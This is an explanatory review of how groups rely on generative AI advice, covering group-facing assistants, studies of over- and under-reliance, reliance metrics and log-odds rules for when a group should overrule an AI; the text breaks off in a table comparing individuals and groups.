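# Appropriate reliance on generative AI in groups: how group composition and context of use shape it

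## Groups that work with generative AI, and the question of how far to rely on it

Generative AI is software that produces new text, speech, images or code on request, using patterns learned from very large collections of existing material. Well-known examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Most people first used these systems alone. Working groups now also use them in meetings and shared chats, and must decide how much to rely on the answers.

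Suppose the five members of a charity's board have half an hour to decide which of three schools should receive a science grant. One member asks an AI to review the applications, and it recommends the second school, with a page of fluent reasons. Another member, who once taught in that school's district, thinks the figures behind the recommendation are out of date but can't prove it during the meeting. The other three don't know the district or how the AI arrived at its answer, and they have to decide whether to trust the recommendation or her judgment.

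The board has over-relied on the AI if its members side with it when it is wrong, and under-relied if they side with their colleague when the AI is right. Appropriate reliance means following the AI where that improves the result and overruling it where it does not. There is no fixed rate for this, so a board that accepts nine recommendations in ten may be relying well or badly, depending on which one it refused.

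Reliance in this sense is the behaviour of letting an AI's output shape one's decision or work. Trust is an attitude, and a person's trust in an AI can easily differ from their reliance on it. A board member who distrusts the AI may still vote for its choice because time has run out, and one who trusts it may vote the other way because the grant's rules exclude the school it picked. To tell whether the AI influenced the decision, one also needs to know the board's initial judgement, meaning what it would have decided before seeing the output. If all five members already favoured the second school, a recommendation that agrees with them may have changed nothing.

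Group composition means the number of members and their knowledge, ways of thinking, status, backgrounds and access to the AI. Context of use means the task, its stakes, the time available and the institution in which the group works. If the board had two more former teachers, or a week instead of half an hour, both how much it should defer to the AI and how much it does could change.

### Private assistants, shared assistants and agents that speak unprompted

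Groups usually use AI in one of three ways. A private assistant answers one member, and the others do not see the exchange. A shared assistant contributes where the whole group can see it. An agent can also contribute without being asked. This third way overlaps with the other two, because an unprompted contribution can go to one member or to the whole group.

The board's problem is different in each case. A member with a private assistant might present its recommendation as her own opinion, and her colleagues would not know to question the AI. With a shared assistant, all five members read the same output. An agent that acts unprompted might post its recommendation before any member has formed a view.

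For a long time, most commercial products were of the private kind. McCann's *From Assistant to Facilitator* (2025) reports that when Microsoft announced a set of agents for teams in September 2025, it said AI had until then "largely been a personal assistant". By early December 2026, organisations could get all three arrangements, sometimes in a single product. The clearest example is Claude Tag, a version of Claude for the workplace chat service Slack. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), it replies privately to direct messages, while in a channel one Claude serves everybody, so anyone can see its work and continue where a colleague left off. If an organisation enables what Anthropic calls "ambient" behaviour, Claude also volunteers information and follows up on neglected threads.

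In August 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude Tag decides when to contribute without being asked. Previously, a small classifier looked at each new message in isolation. Claude now reads the surrounding conversation and either replies, opens a thread for longer work, passes the message to work already under way, or stays silent. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) gives the example of two engineers, one with a theory about a bug and the other with evidence for it. Neither has asked for help, but Claude starts the investigation and brings them both in. Anthropic reports that Claude Tag is roughly 30% better at judging when to respond, but this figure does not measure whether teams are right to follow its contributions. Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds* explains that any member can make a channel quieter, and can also remove Claude from it unless an administrator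 has restricted that command.

In video meetings, AI that participants share is further along than AI that contributes unprompted. Claude Meetings, a beta feature that Anthropic introduced in November 2026, adds Claude to Google Meet calls as a visible participant. Sugue (2026) reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Meetings for live video calls* that people can question it aloud or in the chat and that it replies in writing by default. It leaves when someone from outside the organisation joins, unless an administrator allows otherwise. Facilitator, an agent for Microsoft Teams, answers questions in the meeting chat, where all participants except external ones can see its updates. So far, its unprompted contributions are mostly procedural. It warns people that time is up, prompts them for goals if the meeting has no agenda, and recaps decisions and open questions at half-time. A version that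 would answer a factual question when nobody in the meeting does was due in December 2026, but Microsoft (2026) has postponed it to February 2027 and expects it to speak less than once per meeting.

Gillin (2026) reports in *AI is everywhere in Zoom product blitz* that Zoom plans a live meeting assistant that will privately suggest answers to the person using it, and that its redesigned chat is open to agents as well as employees. The software agent OpenClaw can join a meeting and speak its replies aloud. *ChatMuse* (Zhou, Alghofaili and colleagues, 2026) presents a research prototype of a proactive assistant that supplies information through a headset during face-to-face conversation in a small group.

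OpenAI piloted group chats in which several people shared one ChatGPT, but nobody has been able to create or join a new one since 9 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. Claude Tag replaced an older Slack app in which, as Anthropic's *Using Claude in Slack* explains, the person who asked saw a private draft, could edit it, and then chose whether to post it to the thread. One member therefore judged the answer fit to show before the group saw it. When Claude posts straight into the channel, the whole group has to judge the answer without that first check.

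### Why findings about single users do not carry over

A large body of research examines how one person uses advice from one AI. These results can't simply be applied to each member of a group, because a group's reliance is not the average of its members' reliance. Suppose that each of the five board members, working alone, would have a 20% chance of noticing a certain kind of error in the AI's answer, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If a single objection is enough to make everyone look again and see the problem, that is also the board's chance of catching the error. If the board simply votes, and those who noticed nothing vote with the AI, at least three members must notice on their own, and the chance falls to about 6%. A study of single users would measure the 20% rate, but that rate alone would not show which group result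 to expect.

Assuming that members judge independently is also optimistic, because those who read the same persuasive page at the same moment, or who hear a senior colleague approve of it, may well miss the same things. A member's doubt helps the group only if somebody voices it, and doing so carries a social risk that a lone user doesn't face. Members may also feel less responsible for checking than a lone user would, since each of five board members can suppose that one of the other four has checked.

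Remedies designed for individual users may not work for groups either. Designers often try to improve a single user's reliance with explicit signals, such as a confidence score or an explanation of the AI's answer. Johnson, Peralta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Collaborative GenAI Agents in Synchronous Group Settings*, give two reasons to expect less from such signals in synchronous collaboration, where members interact at the same time in a room, a call or a live chat. People in a discussion are already attending to one another and to the task, so more indicators could overwhelm them. Teams are also likely to consult an AI for perspectives that no member present has, and then none of them may be able to judge the answer. The second reason seems stronger, because a group can deal with overload by assigning one member to watch the indicators, but that does not supply the expertise needed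 to judge the answer.

Agents that speak unprompted add a further difficulty, since much of the single-user research assumes that the person decides when to ask. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), a study of 18 pairs in discussion with a generative AI agent, also argues that proactive agents in group discussions raise challenges that traditional research on human-AI collaboration does not consider.

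### The study that posed the question

Johnson and her co-authors were among the first to treat appropriate reliance as something that depends on the group. They recruited 25 professionals in six existing teams of three to six people, through a North American university and their own professional networks. The teams were a developer group for virtual and mixed reality, the board of a science-education charity, two university staff teams, a student-run organisation and a legal and licensing group working on AI policy.

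Each team attended a two-hour workshop. Members first discussed how they solve problems together, watched three videos of imagined AI collaborators, including a clip of Tony Stark and his assistant JARVIS from the Marvel films, and sketched an ideal workspace. They then put on mixed-reality headsets, which overlay digital objects on the physical room, and saw AI agents with human-like bodies seated around their table. The researchers called this mock-up a "provotype", or provocative prototype, which designers build to prompt debate about a possible future rather than to develop a product.

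Participants discussed whether their city should install street lights with cameras and sensors. There were as many agents as people, and each agent played an expert in technology, sustainability or ethics. For five minutes, everyone could talk with all the agents. For the next five, each participant could talk only with their assigned agent and heard only that agent's replies. The team then returned to a joint discussion. A GPT language model generated what the agents said, but in the joint discussion a member of the research team watched and controlled when an agent raised its hand or spoke, a technique known as Wizard of Oz. The timing of the agents' interruptions therefore reflected human judgment.

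After a break, the participants built their ideal agents out of Lego, first individually and then as a team, and wrote down their hopes and concerns. Three to seven days later, the researchers interviewed 19 of the 25 individually, out of their colleagues' hearing, for 30 to 45 minutes each. They then coded the transcripts and grouped the results into themes.

Participants foresaw people relying on agents both too little and too much. A few predicted that people would dismiss a valuable point merely because an agent had made it, or would take an agent's opinion over a teammate's. Several worried that a constantly available agent would make it too easy to skip the thinking. If it has the right answer at once, one asked, "why do we need to brainstorm?" Another wanted to instruct an agent to take the team only 50% or 80% of the way to a solution. Participants also recognised that it would be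 hard to judge an agent's contribution in real time without expertise in the relevant field. Teams said they were willing to answer for decisions involving AI if they had additional procedures for fact-checking and human oversight. They saw advantages in both more and less human-looking agents, and in letting either everyone or only some people hear an agent's answers.

Drawing on this material, Johnson and colleagues proposed that working out how to represent AI agents to foster appropriate reliance in groups will be "heavily influenced by both group composition and the specific context of use". In context, this refers to an agent's appearance and perceived role, which is narrower than reliance as a whole. They also called for research into how members' differing life experiences affect a team's view of an agent, and into when a shared or an individual AI works better. They did not specify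 which features of a group matter most, or the direction of each one's effect.

The study could not settle that, because it gathered expectations and did not measure reliance. It did not record what teams would have decided before hearing the agents, and there is no established correct answer to whether a city should install smart street lights, so the teams' decisions could not be scored. The six teams also differed in size, profession, age and familiarity with technology all at once, so the study could not show which of those differences mattered. The researchers chose an exploratory design to let people think about a technology that they could not yet use at work. They acknowledge that the subject probably attracted people who like new technology, and that most participants had little experience of AI or mixed reality. The participants' expectations also rest on the models of early 2025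 or before. One participant refused to let an AI make decisions because the systems of the day were "so confidently wrong". The much stronger models of late 2026 may or may not have changed that judgement.

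## What makes a group's reliance appropriate

Unlike the question about smart street lights, the questions most researchers use to measure reliance have a known answer, such as whether a hotel review is genuine or fake. The researchers record the initial judgement, then the AI's output, then the final decision. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) bases two ratios on this sequence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, ten of which used this approach.

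### Two ratios, and why agreement is not enough

Relative AI reliance is the rate at which a person switches to the AI's answer when their initial judgement was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which a person keeps their initial judgement when it was right and the AI was wrong.

relative AI reliance = (wrong at first, AI right, right in the end) ÷ (wrong at first, AI right)

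relative self-reliance = (right at first, AI wrong, right in the end) ÷ (right at first, AI wrong)

Neither relative AI reliance nor relative self-reliance is a good measure of appropriate reliance on its own. Someone who copies the AI every time scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

To try out the measure, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people, recruited online, to sort 16 hotel reviews into genuine and fake, first alone and then with advice from a classifier. They chose the reviews so that the advice was wrong half the time. With plain advice, people switched to the right answer in 30% of the cases where the AI could have corrected them (relative AI reliance), and kept their own right answer in 72% of the cases where it could have misled them (relative self-reliance). When the classifier also highlighted the words its classification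 was based on, relative AI reliance rose to 39%, while relative self-reliance barely changed. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in *Beyond AI advice*, across ten datasets with tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. People adopted correct opposing advice 34% of the time and resisted incorrect advice 80% of the time. Individuals in these experiments therefore under-relied far more often than they over-relied, at least when they had already committed to an answer.

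A simpler measure, how often people end up agreeing with the AI when it is wrong, would also count mistakes they would have made without it. Suppose two groups each face 100 yes-or-no questions on which the AI is wrong, and each ends up agreeing with it on 44. Group A had 30 wrong before it saw the AI's answers, and kept those answers. The AI misled it on 14 of the 70 questions it had right, so its relative self-reliance is 80%. Group B had only 10 wrong at the start, so the AI misled it on 34 of 90, and its relative self-reliance is 62%. B abandoned its correct answers at almost twice the rate A did. This difference matters a good deal in the hotel-review experiment, because participants working alone were right only about 55% of the time and would have matched many of the classifier's errors by luck.

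However, ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use what they call the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final decision. The table compares this view with the two ratios for all eight possible sequences.

| Initial judgement | AI's advice | Final decision | Under the two ratios | Under the traditional view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | correct AI reliance | appropriate |
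| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | under-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | correct self-reliance | appropriate |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | over-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | left out | over-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | left out | appropriate |
| right | right | right | left out | appropriate |
| right | right | wrong | left out | under-reliance |

The ratios leave out the last four rows because, when the AI confirms what people already think, nobody can tell whose judgement they followed. This rule is sensible for assigning responsibility, but it hides some real effects. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on trivia tournaments in which each team of people worked with two AI systems. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other offered the right one, the team failed to take the right answer 64.5% of the time.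 If the team had worked only with the AI that repeated its error, the ratios would have left out the case, even though the AI's agreement may well have stopped the team from thinking again. The ratios also omit some good outcomes. The teams found the right answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither they nor the AIs had it at first, which Schemmer and colleagues would class as collaboration rather than reliance.

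### Whose judgement counts as the group's

A person has one initial judgement, but a group can have several. A researcher could take the answer that most members give privately, average the members' answers with more weight for more confident members, or let the group talk and record the answer it settles on. These answers can differ, in which case the group's score depends on which one the researcher picks.

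Suppose three people answer four yes-or-no questions. On questions 1 and 3, two of them lean towards the wrong answer with 55% confidence, and the third is 90% sure of the right one. A vote gives the wrong answer by two to one. But averaging their confidence in the right answer (45%, 45% and 90%) gives 60%, which favours the right answer. They then discuss the questions before seeing the AI's output. On question 1 the two persuade the third to switch to the wrong answer, and on question 3 she persuades them to switch to the right one. Everybody is right about question 2 and wrong about question 4, both before and after the discussion.

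| Question | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted average | After discussion | AI's advice | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | right | right | right | wrong | right |
| 3 | wrong | right | right | right | right |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| **Relative self-reliance** | 100% | 50% | 100% | | |
| **Relative AI reliance** | 50% | 0% | 0% | | |

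The three baselines give three different pairs of scores, even though the people, the advice and the final decisions are the same in every column. If the researcher uses the vote, the AI gets credit on question 3 for a correction that a colleague had already made, and if they use the average, it gets blamed on question 1 for an error that the discussion had already produced.

For a group that normally talks before it decides, the answer it gives after discussion seems the best choice of initial judgement, because that judgement is supposed to be what the group would have done without the AI. Gor and colleagues had their teams confer and give an agreed answer before the AIs' suggestions appeared. But asking a group to commit to an answer gives it a position to defend, so the measurement may change how the group treats the advice. This approach also doesn't fit a group that reads the AI's answer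 before talking, because that group never reaches an unaided joint judgement.

Natali, Marconi and colleagues faced the second difficulty in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, a study of six groups of four students solving logic puzzles. Each student first answered alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Some groups then discussed the puzzle and agreed on an answer before consulting a simulated AI, while others consulted it straight away. Because only some groups gave a joint answer before consulting the AI, a comparison between the two kinds of group has to use a vote or an average of the private answers as the baseline for all of them. Scoring some groups against a discussion and others against a vote would confuse the effect of the AI's timing with the effect of the baseline. It is safest to collect private answers whenever possible, add a joint answer where the design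 allows one, and report the ratios for each. Private answers work as a baseline only if no member has already consulted an AI assistant privately.

### When a group should overrule the AI

The ratios can be used to judge a decision only once the right answer is known, so they don't help a group that has to decide now. Fok and Weld (2023) object to this kind of grading on principle in *In Search of Verifiability*. They imagine two loan applicants with identical records, about whom an AI gives identical advice. One repays and the other defaults, so following the advice counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the two apart. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which following the AI is appropriate if one has reason to expect it to do better than one's own judgement, and inappropriate otherwise. If a person is right 60% of the time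 and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should follow the AI, and doing so is appropriate even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

For a group, the same standard turns into a rule about how many members must object before they overrule the AI. Take a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand and both kinds of mistake cost the same. Suppose also that each opinion is right with a known probability *p*, and that the errors are independent. By Bayes' rule, each opinion then multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by *p*/(1 − *p*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so every opinion has a weight of

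weight = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

and the group should choose the answer with the larger total. A coin-flipper, at 50%, has a weight of zero. A member who is right 55% of the time has a weight of 0.20, one at 70% has 0.85 and one at 90% has 2.20. An AI that is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39, and one at 95% has 2.94.

If *n* members are all equally accurate and *k* of them object, the objectors' weight less that of the members who side with the AI is (2*k* − *n*) times one member's weight. The group should overrule an AI of accuracy *a* when

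(2*k* − *n*) × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) > ln(*a* / (1 − *a*))

Suppose each person is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. If each judgment is weighted by its log odds of being right, a person's has a weight of 0.85 and the AI's has a weight of 1.39, so one person alone should always follow the AI. In a group of three, if two members disagree with the AI, they outweigh the third by only 0.85, so the group should still follow the AI. If all three disagree, their combined weight is 2.54, and the group should overrule it.

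A group of three that overrules the AI only when all three members disagree with it does better than either the AI or the group alone. When the AI is right, which happens 80% of the time, the group goes wrong only if all three members are mistaken, a chance of 0.3³, or 2.7%. When the AI is wrong, the group recovers only if all three are right, a chance of 0.7³, or 34.3%. The group is therefore right in 0.8 × 97.3% + 0.2 × 34.3% = 84.7% of cases, compared with 80% for the AI alone and 78.4% for the three people voting without it. A group that overrules the AI by simple majority, as committees are used to doing, would do worse than if it always followed the AI.

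A group of five members who are each right 70% of the time should overrule the AI only when at least four of them object. The group is right 88.1% of the time under this rule. Its accuracy falls to 83.2% if all five must object and to 83.7% if three objections are enough.

As Fok and Weld point out, a person who knows only their own and the AI's overall accuracy can never do better than the more accurate of the two, because their best policy is to go with that one's answer every time. Even if none of its members is particularly good at judging the AI's reasoning, a group can do better with a fixed rule based on how many of them object to the AI's answer, because that number gives information about the particular case.

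Berger and colleagues tested a practical scheme that works on the same principle. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. When both people are 70% accurate and the AI is 80% accurate, this matches the log-odds rule, under which the AI is overruled if both people disagree with it. The scheme would then be right 82.6% of the time if errors were independent. The researchers simulated it on the ten real datasets using recorded judgements, and compared it with letting a person see the AI's advice and decide. The scheme was more accurate on every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

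The correct policy depends on both the members and the AI, as the next table shows. Each cell gives the number of objections that would justify overruling the AI.

| Group | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member at 70% | never | never | never |
| Three members at 55% | never | never | never |
| Three members at 70% | all three | never | never |
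| Five members at 70% | at least four | all five | never |
| Three members at 90% | at least two | all three | all three |

If members are each right 55% of the time, at least seven must all object to outweigh an AI that is right 80% of the time. Three members who are each right 70% of the time should stop overruling the AI, even when they all object, once its accuracy passes 92.7%. For five such members, the threshold is 98.6%. A group's habit of overruling the AI can therefore become a mistake when the AI improves, even if the members stay the same. Suppose three members at 70% have learned to overrule an 80% AI when they all object. If they keep this habit with a 95% AI, the group will be right 94.2% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone. If they overrule it by majority vote, the group's accuracy stays at 78.4% however accurate the AI becomes.

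Group members rarely know the same amount about a question. On the charity's board, the former teacher might be right 90% of the time about her old district, while the others have never been there and are guessing. Their guesses should get no weight, so the board should side with her against an AI that is right 80% of the time, even though she would lose a vote, but not against one that is right 95% of the time. The AI's accuracy should be measured on questions of this kind, because an AI that gets 95% of general questions right may do much worse on one district's school figures.

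The calculation also shows a problem with Schemmer and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance, which requires people with AI to do better than both the people alone and the AI alone. Three members at 70% can't beat an AI at 95% by any voting rule. The best they can do is follow it every time, which gives them exactly 95%, and the definition would count this as a failure. Human–AI teams have also often missed this standard in practice. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* notes that in earlier research, such teams did worse on average than the better of the two alone, though a reanalysis led by the institute's researchers suggests that this verdict was too pessimistic.

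A fairer test measures how far a group falls short of the best use of the information it had. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sets up such a benchmark for individuals. It compares people's results with what they would get by optimally combining their own predictions with the AI's, and it separates two kinds of lost accuracy. The first comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and the second from following it about the right number of times but on the wrong cases. The approach does not require a single decision-maker, and a group that overrules its AI at the right rate but because of the wrong objections would have the second kind of loss.

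### When opinions share their evidence

Everything so far assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't. The tie-breakers in Berger and colleagues' study had not seen the AI's answer, so if errors were independent, they should have been right equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. Instead, they were right 71% of the time when the AI was right but only 47% of the time when it was wrong, so people tended to make errors on the same cases as the AI.

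Members of a group can also share mistakes with one another. If the three members at 70% have all read the same newspaper article and always reach the same answer, they object unanimously whenever they disagree with the AI. Under the rule, they therefore overrule it every time, and their accuracy falls from 84.7% to 70%. Even if they share a single source on only about a third of the questions and judge independently on the rest, they do no better than if they had followed the AI.

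When a member and the AI rely on the same evidence, the member may make a different mistake by treating the AI's answer as an independent second opinion. Economists call this correlation neglect. Suppose a member who is 70% likely to be right and an AI that is 80% likely to be right give the same answer. If their evidence is separate, the odds that the answer is right are 7/3 × 4, or about nine to one, so she can be about 90% sure. If the AI has already used everything she knows, their agreement adds no information, and she can be only 80% sure.

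In late November 2026 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) publicised a study of this error. Zewe (2026) begins *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* by warning that even the most capable assistant won't improve the accuracy of someone who doesn't realise that it is repeating what they already know. The paper, Kong, Lyu and colleagues' *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), is mainly a mathematical model, and its data support a rather different emphasis.

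The model treats evidence as separate cues. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has, so an overlap of 0.5 means that half of the AI's cues are new to her. She adds her own log-odds to the AI's, as in the rule above, but she can distort the sum by ignoring the overlap and by giving the AI more or less weight than it deserves. Kong and colleagues call this weight trust, but in the previous section's terms it is closer to reliance, because they infer it from what people do.

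They use these ingredients to work out when AI assistance makes a person less accurate than she would be alone. If she ignores overlap completely, this can happen only when the overlap exceeds 1 − trust/2 and the AI is too weak for its new evidence to make up for the double counting. She is at risk above 50% overlap if she gives the AI full weight, and above 75% if she gives it half the proper weight. Some undertrust therefore protects people who can't tell old evidence from new. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), an earlier theoretical paper by the same researchers, argues that a stronger AI need not overlap less with what people know. If it draws more cues at random from the same pool, the share of its cues that a given person already has stays about the same.

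To test the model, Kong and colleagues reanalysed ChatBench, an existing experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker had either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b as an assistant. The reanalysis uses the part in which workers answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw the AI's response and answered again. Keeping only the cases in which the AI had recommended a definite answer left 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers on 389 questions.

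AI assistance raised the workers' accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% the model would have scored alone. Those with Llama reached 79.5%, statistically indistinguishable from that model's own 78.7%. Workers gave the AI only an estimated 28.5% of the weight that an ideal reasoner would have given it. They did not ignore overlap entirely, but the data could not show how much of it they noticed.

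The estimated overlap was small, at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. By subject, it was about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. At the weight these workers gave the AI, the model's formula implies that overlap becomes a danger only above about 86%, even for people who ignore it completely. So the experiment gives no sign that repeated evidence harmed these workers. They lost accuracy, at least with the stronger AI, by giving its advice too little weight. The warning that leads MIT's announcement follows from the model, but it does not describe what happened in the experiment.

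Kong and colleagues also simulated using a calibrated rule to pick the answer more likely to be right whenever a worker and the AI disagreed. With GPT-4o, the rule sided with the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. In the researchers' view, this was because the rule used only the worker's stated confidence and the AI's average accuracy on the question, whereas the workers could read the AI's reasoning and sometimes see that it was bad. The log-odds rule for groups has the same limitation, so it is a good starting point when members can't assess the AI's argument but a poor substitute for the judgment of a member who can.

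The 28.5% figure has limitations. The researchers measured the AI's evidence by how often it answered each question correctly in up to 50 attempts, but the workers saw only one response and could not know that rate. Some of the apparent undertrust may therefore be reasonable caution about an AI of unknown quality. Both models are also much less capable than those of late 2026, and the workers had no colleagues to consult.

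In a group the overlap could easily be larger than in ChatBench, because members share sources with one another as well as with the AI. A group should therefore count the separate grounds for a view rather than the members who hold it. If the former teacher says that the school figures are out of date and three colleagues object because she said so, the board has one objection. If three members who know nothing about the district support the AI's choice because its page of reasons persuaded them, their support adds no weight to that choice. Private judgements made before anyone saw the output are useful here too, because they show which members brought something of their own.

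### Plans, designs and texts

Much of what groups ask a generative AI for has no single right answer. Suppose the board asks one for a plan to spend the science grant. The board keeps the overall structure, rewrites the budget, drops a section on teacher training and adds a school visit that one member thought of while reading the draft. It has neither simply followed the AI nor overruled it, and nobody can mark the final plan right or wrong. Often there is no initial judgement either, because the group had no plan before it asked. The two ratios can't be calculated without these inputs. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have developed measures of appropriate reliance mostly on classification tasks with fixed answers, and they describe suitable measures for generative AI as "highly underexplored".

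Psychologists who study human groups place tasks on a scale from intellective to judgmental. Intellective tasks, such as a mathematics puzzle, have an answer that one member can demonstrate to the rest, while judgmental tasks depend on values or taste. Fok and Weld report that demonstration requires the group to share a system of terms and rules and have enough information to solve the problem. Members who couldn't find the answer must also be able to recognise it, and the member who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to explain it. Fok and Weld use this idea to explain when an AI's explanations are useful. In the research they surveyed, there were five tasks on which people given explained advice clearly did better than either they or the AI did alone, and in all five the explanation let them check the answer. For example, a line drawn through a maze shows that a way out exists,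 whereas a list of the factors behind a prediction about reoffending doesn't let anyone check whether the prediction is true.

Most plans and reports contain both kinds of material. In the board's plan, for example, it is possible to check whether the budget adds up and whether a quoted enrolment figure is current. Researchers could plant errors in such details and apply the ratios to them. This would detect when groups accept false statements in fluent text, which is an important kind of over-reliance, but it wouldn't show whether the plan is a good use of the money.

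The most common suggestion for the plan as a whole is to judge the result. Fok and Weld advise researchers either to adopt their strategy-graded standard or to drop the term "appropriate reliance" and measure overall performance. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), a preregistered field experiment on generative AI and teamwork, examines broader effects of this kind, including performance, the integration of expertise and social engagement. Amin and colleagues' theory also covers more than right and wrong answers. It defines an AI's value as the reduction in expected loss that its information makes possible beyond what the person already knows. The loss can be any measure of how bad a decision is, including a graded one.

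A group can get good results even when it relies on AI inappropriately. If the AI drafts better plans than the board, a board that copies every draft unread will score well until a draft contains something disastrous. Comparing plans made with and without AI shows whether the AI helped, but not whether the group kept the good parts and threw out the bad ones.

When the output is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice, a measure from older research on how people use advisers. It is the distance people move towards the advice divided by their initial distance from it. If the board meant to spend $40,000 on equipment, the AI suggests $60,000 and the board settles on $50,000, the weight is 0.5. Unlike the two ratios, this measure captures partial reliance, but it doesn't show whether the move was wise, which depends on how much the equipment should have cost.

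Raees and Papangelis suggest also looking at the process: how closely people engage with the output, whether they contest and adjust it, whether they take ownership of the decision, and how their reliance changes over repeated use. This approach is attractive for groups because members say many of their reasons aloud. But more effort doesn't always mean better judgement. A board could argue over every paragraph of a good plan and make it worse, or accept a good plan after a quick but adequate check.

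Of these proposals, the strategy-graded standard carries over best to open-ended work because it can be applied without knowing the right answer afterward. Under this standard, relying on the AI for a part of the plan is appropriate if the board had good reason to expect the AI's version to be better than its own. The former teacher's knowledge justifies rewriting the AI's description of the district's schools, but not its arithmetic. Applying the standard still requires estimating who is likely to do each part better, and there are no accuracy rates for plans, designs and texts to base that estimate on.

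## Do groups over-rely on AI less than individuals do?

Most people probably expect a committee to be harder to mislead than one person. A committee has more chances to spot a mistake, and a member who accepts the AI's answer may have to explain why.

It is just as reasonable to expect groups to over-rely on AI more than individuals do. Members who are unsure may take their colleagues' silence for agreement, and a group that has to agree may adopt the AI's answer to end an argument. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, note that anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees, could grow in a group if every member feels it, or shrink if members hear one another disagree. Research on groups without AI doesn't settle the question, because groups do better than their best member in some studies and worse in others.

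### How readily individuals follow wrong advice

The largest recent set of experiments on individuals comes from Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked details that online text rarely mentions so that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would get them wrong, and it almost always did. Some participants had access to the model's answers and others worked unaided. Everyone could answer "I don't know".

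When participants were not paid for accuracy, those without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and those with it answered 9.2%. Confidence, measured in only one experiment, averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. Participants with the AI also admitted ignorance less often, declining to answer 6% of the questions in the first experiment, compared with 36% for unaided participants.

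Paying participants for accuracy helped, but those with the AI still did much worse than unpaid participants without it. In three of the experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. Among participants with the AI, the payments raised accuracy from 10% to 17% in the first of these experiments, from 11% to 16% in the second and from 7% to 14% in the third. When the advice was optional, paid participants also asked for it less often than unpaid ones.

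These participants seem to have kept at most a third of the answers they would have got right alone (9.2% versus 27.5%). By contrast, the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets resisted wrong advice 80% of the time. The studies used different tasks and samples, and only Berger's participants, not Marcoccia's, had committed to an answer before they saw the advice.

Committing to an answer first offers less protection when the AI can argue back. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it. A model that had been consistently wrong still persuaded participants 48% of the time if they never learned which answers were right, compared with 21% if they got feedback after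 each conversation. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a similar result. In an experiment with 450 people, a 20-cent bonus and instant feedback together raised the rejection of faulty advice from 20% to 42%.

Jones and colleagues also found that participants went along with the model more often than with human advisers (83% against 65%). This is discouraging for groups, because a colleague who objects to the AI's answer may be less persuasive than the AI.

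How much individuals over-rely on AI varies a great deal with feedback, payment and whether they answered before seeing the AI's advice. A group's rate of over-reliance therefore shows little by itself about whether groups over-rely less than individuals. Useful experiments give individuals and groups the same task and the same AI.

### Two direct comparisons

Chiang and her co-authors ran the larger of two such experiments. It predates the wide use of generative AI in groups and used COMPAS, a commercial risk score that several US states have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Online workers in the United States read short profiles of real defendants, saw whether COMPAS predicted a new offence within two years, and made their own prediction. They earned 40 cents for each correct answer.

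The workers first practised alone, with feedback, on cases where COMPAS was right 62.5% of the time and they were right 63.1% of the time. The researchers then randomly assigned them to judge six more defendants, either alone or in anonymous groups of three that had to reach agreement by text chat. The final data cover 93 individuals and 92 groups.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 60% | 73% |
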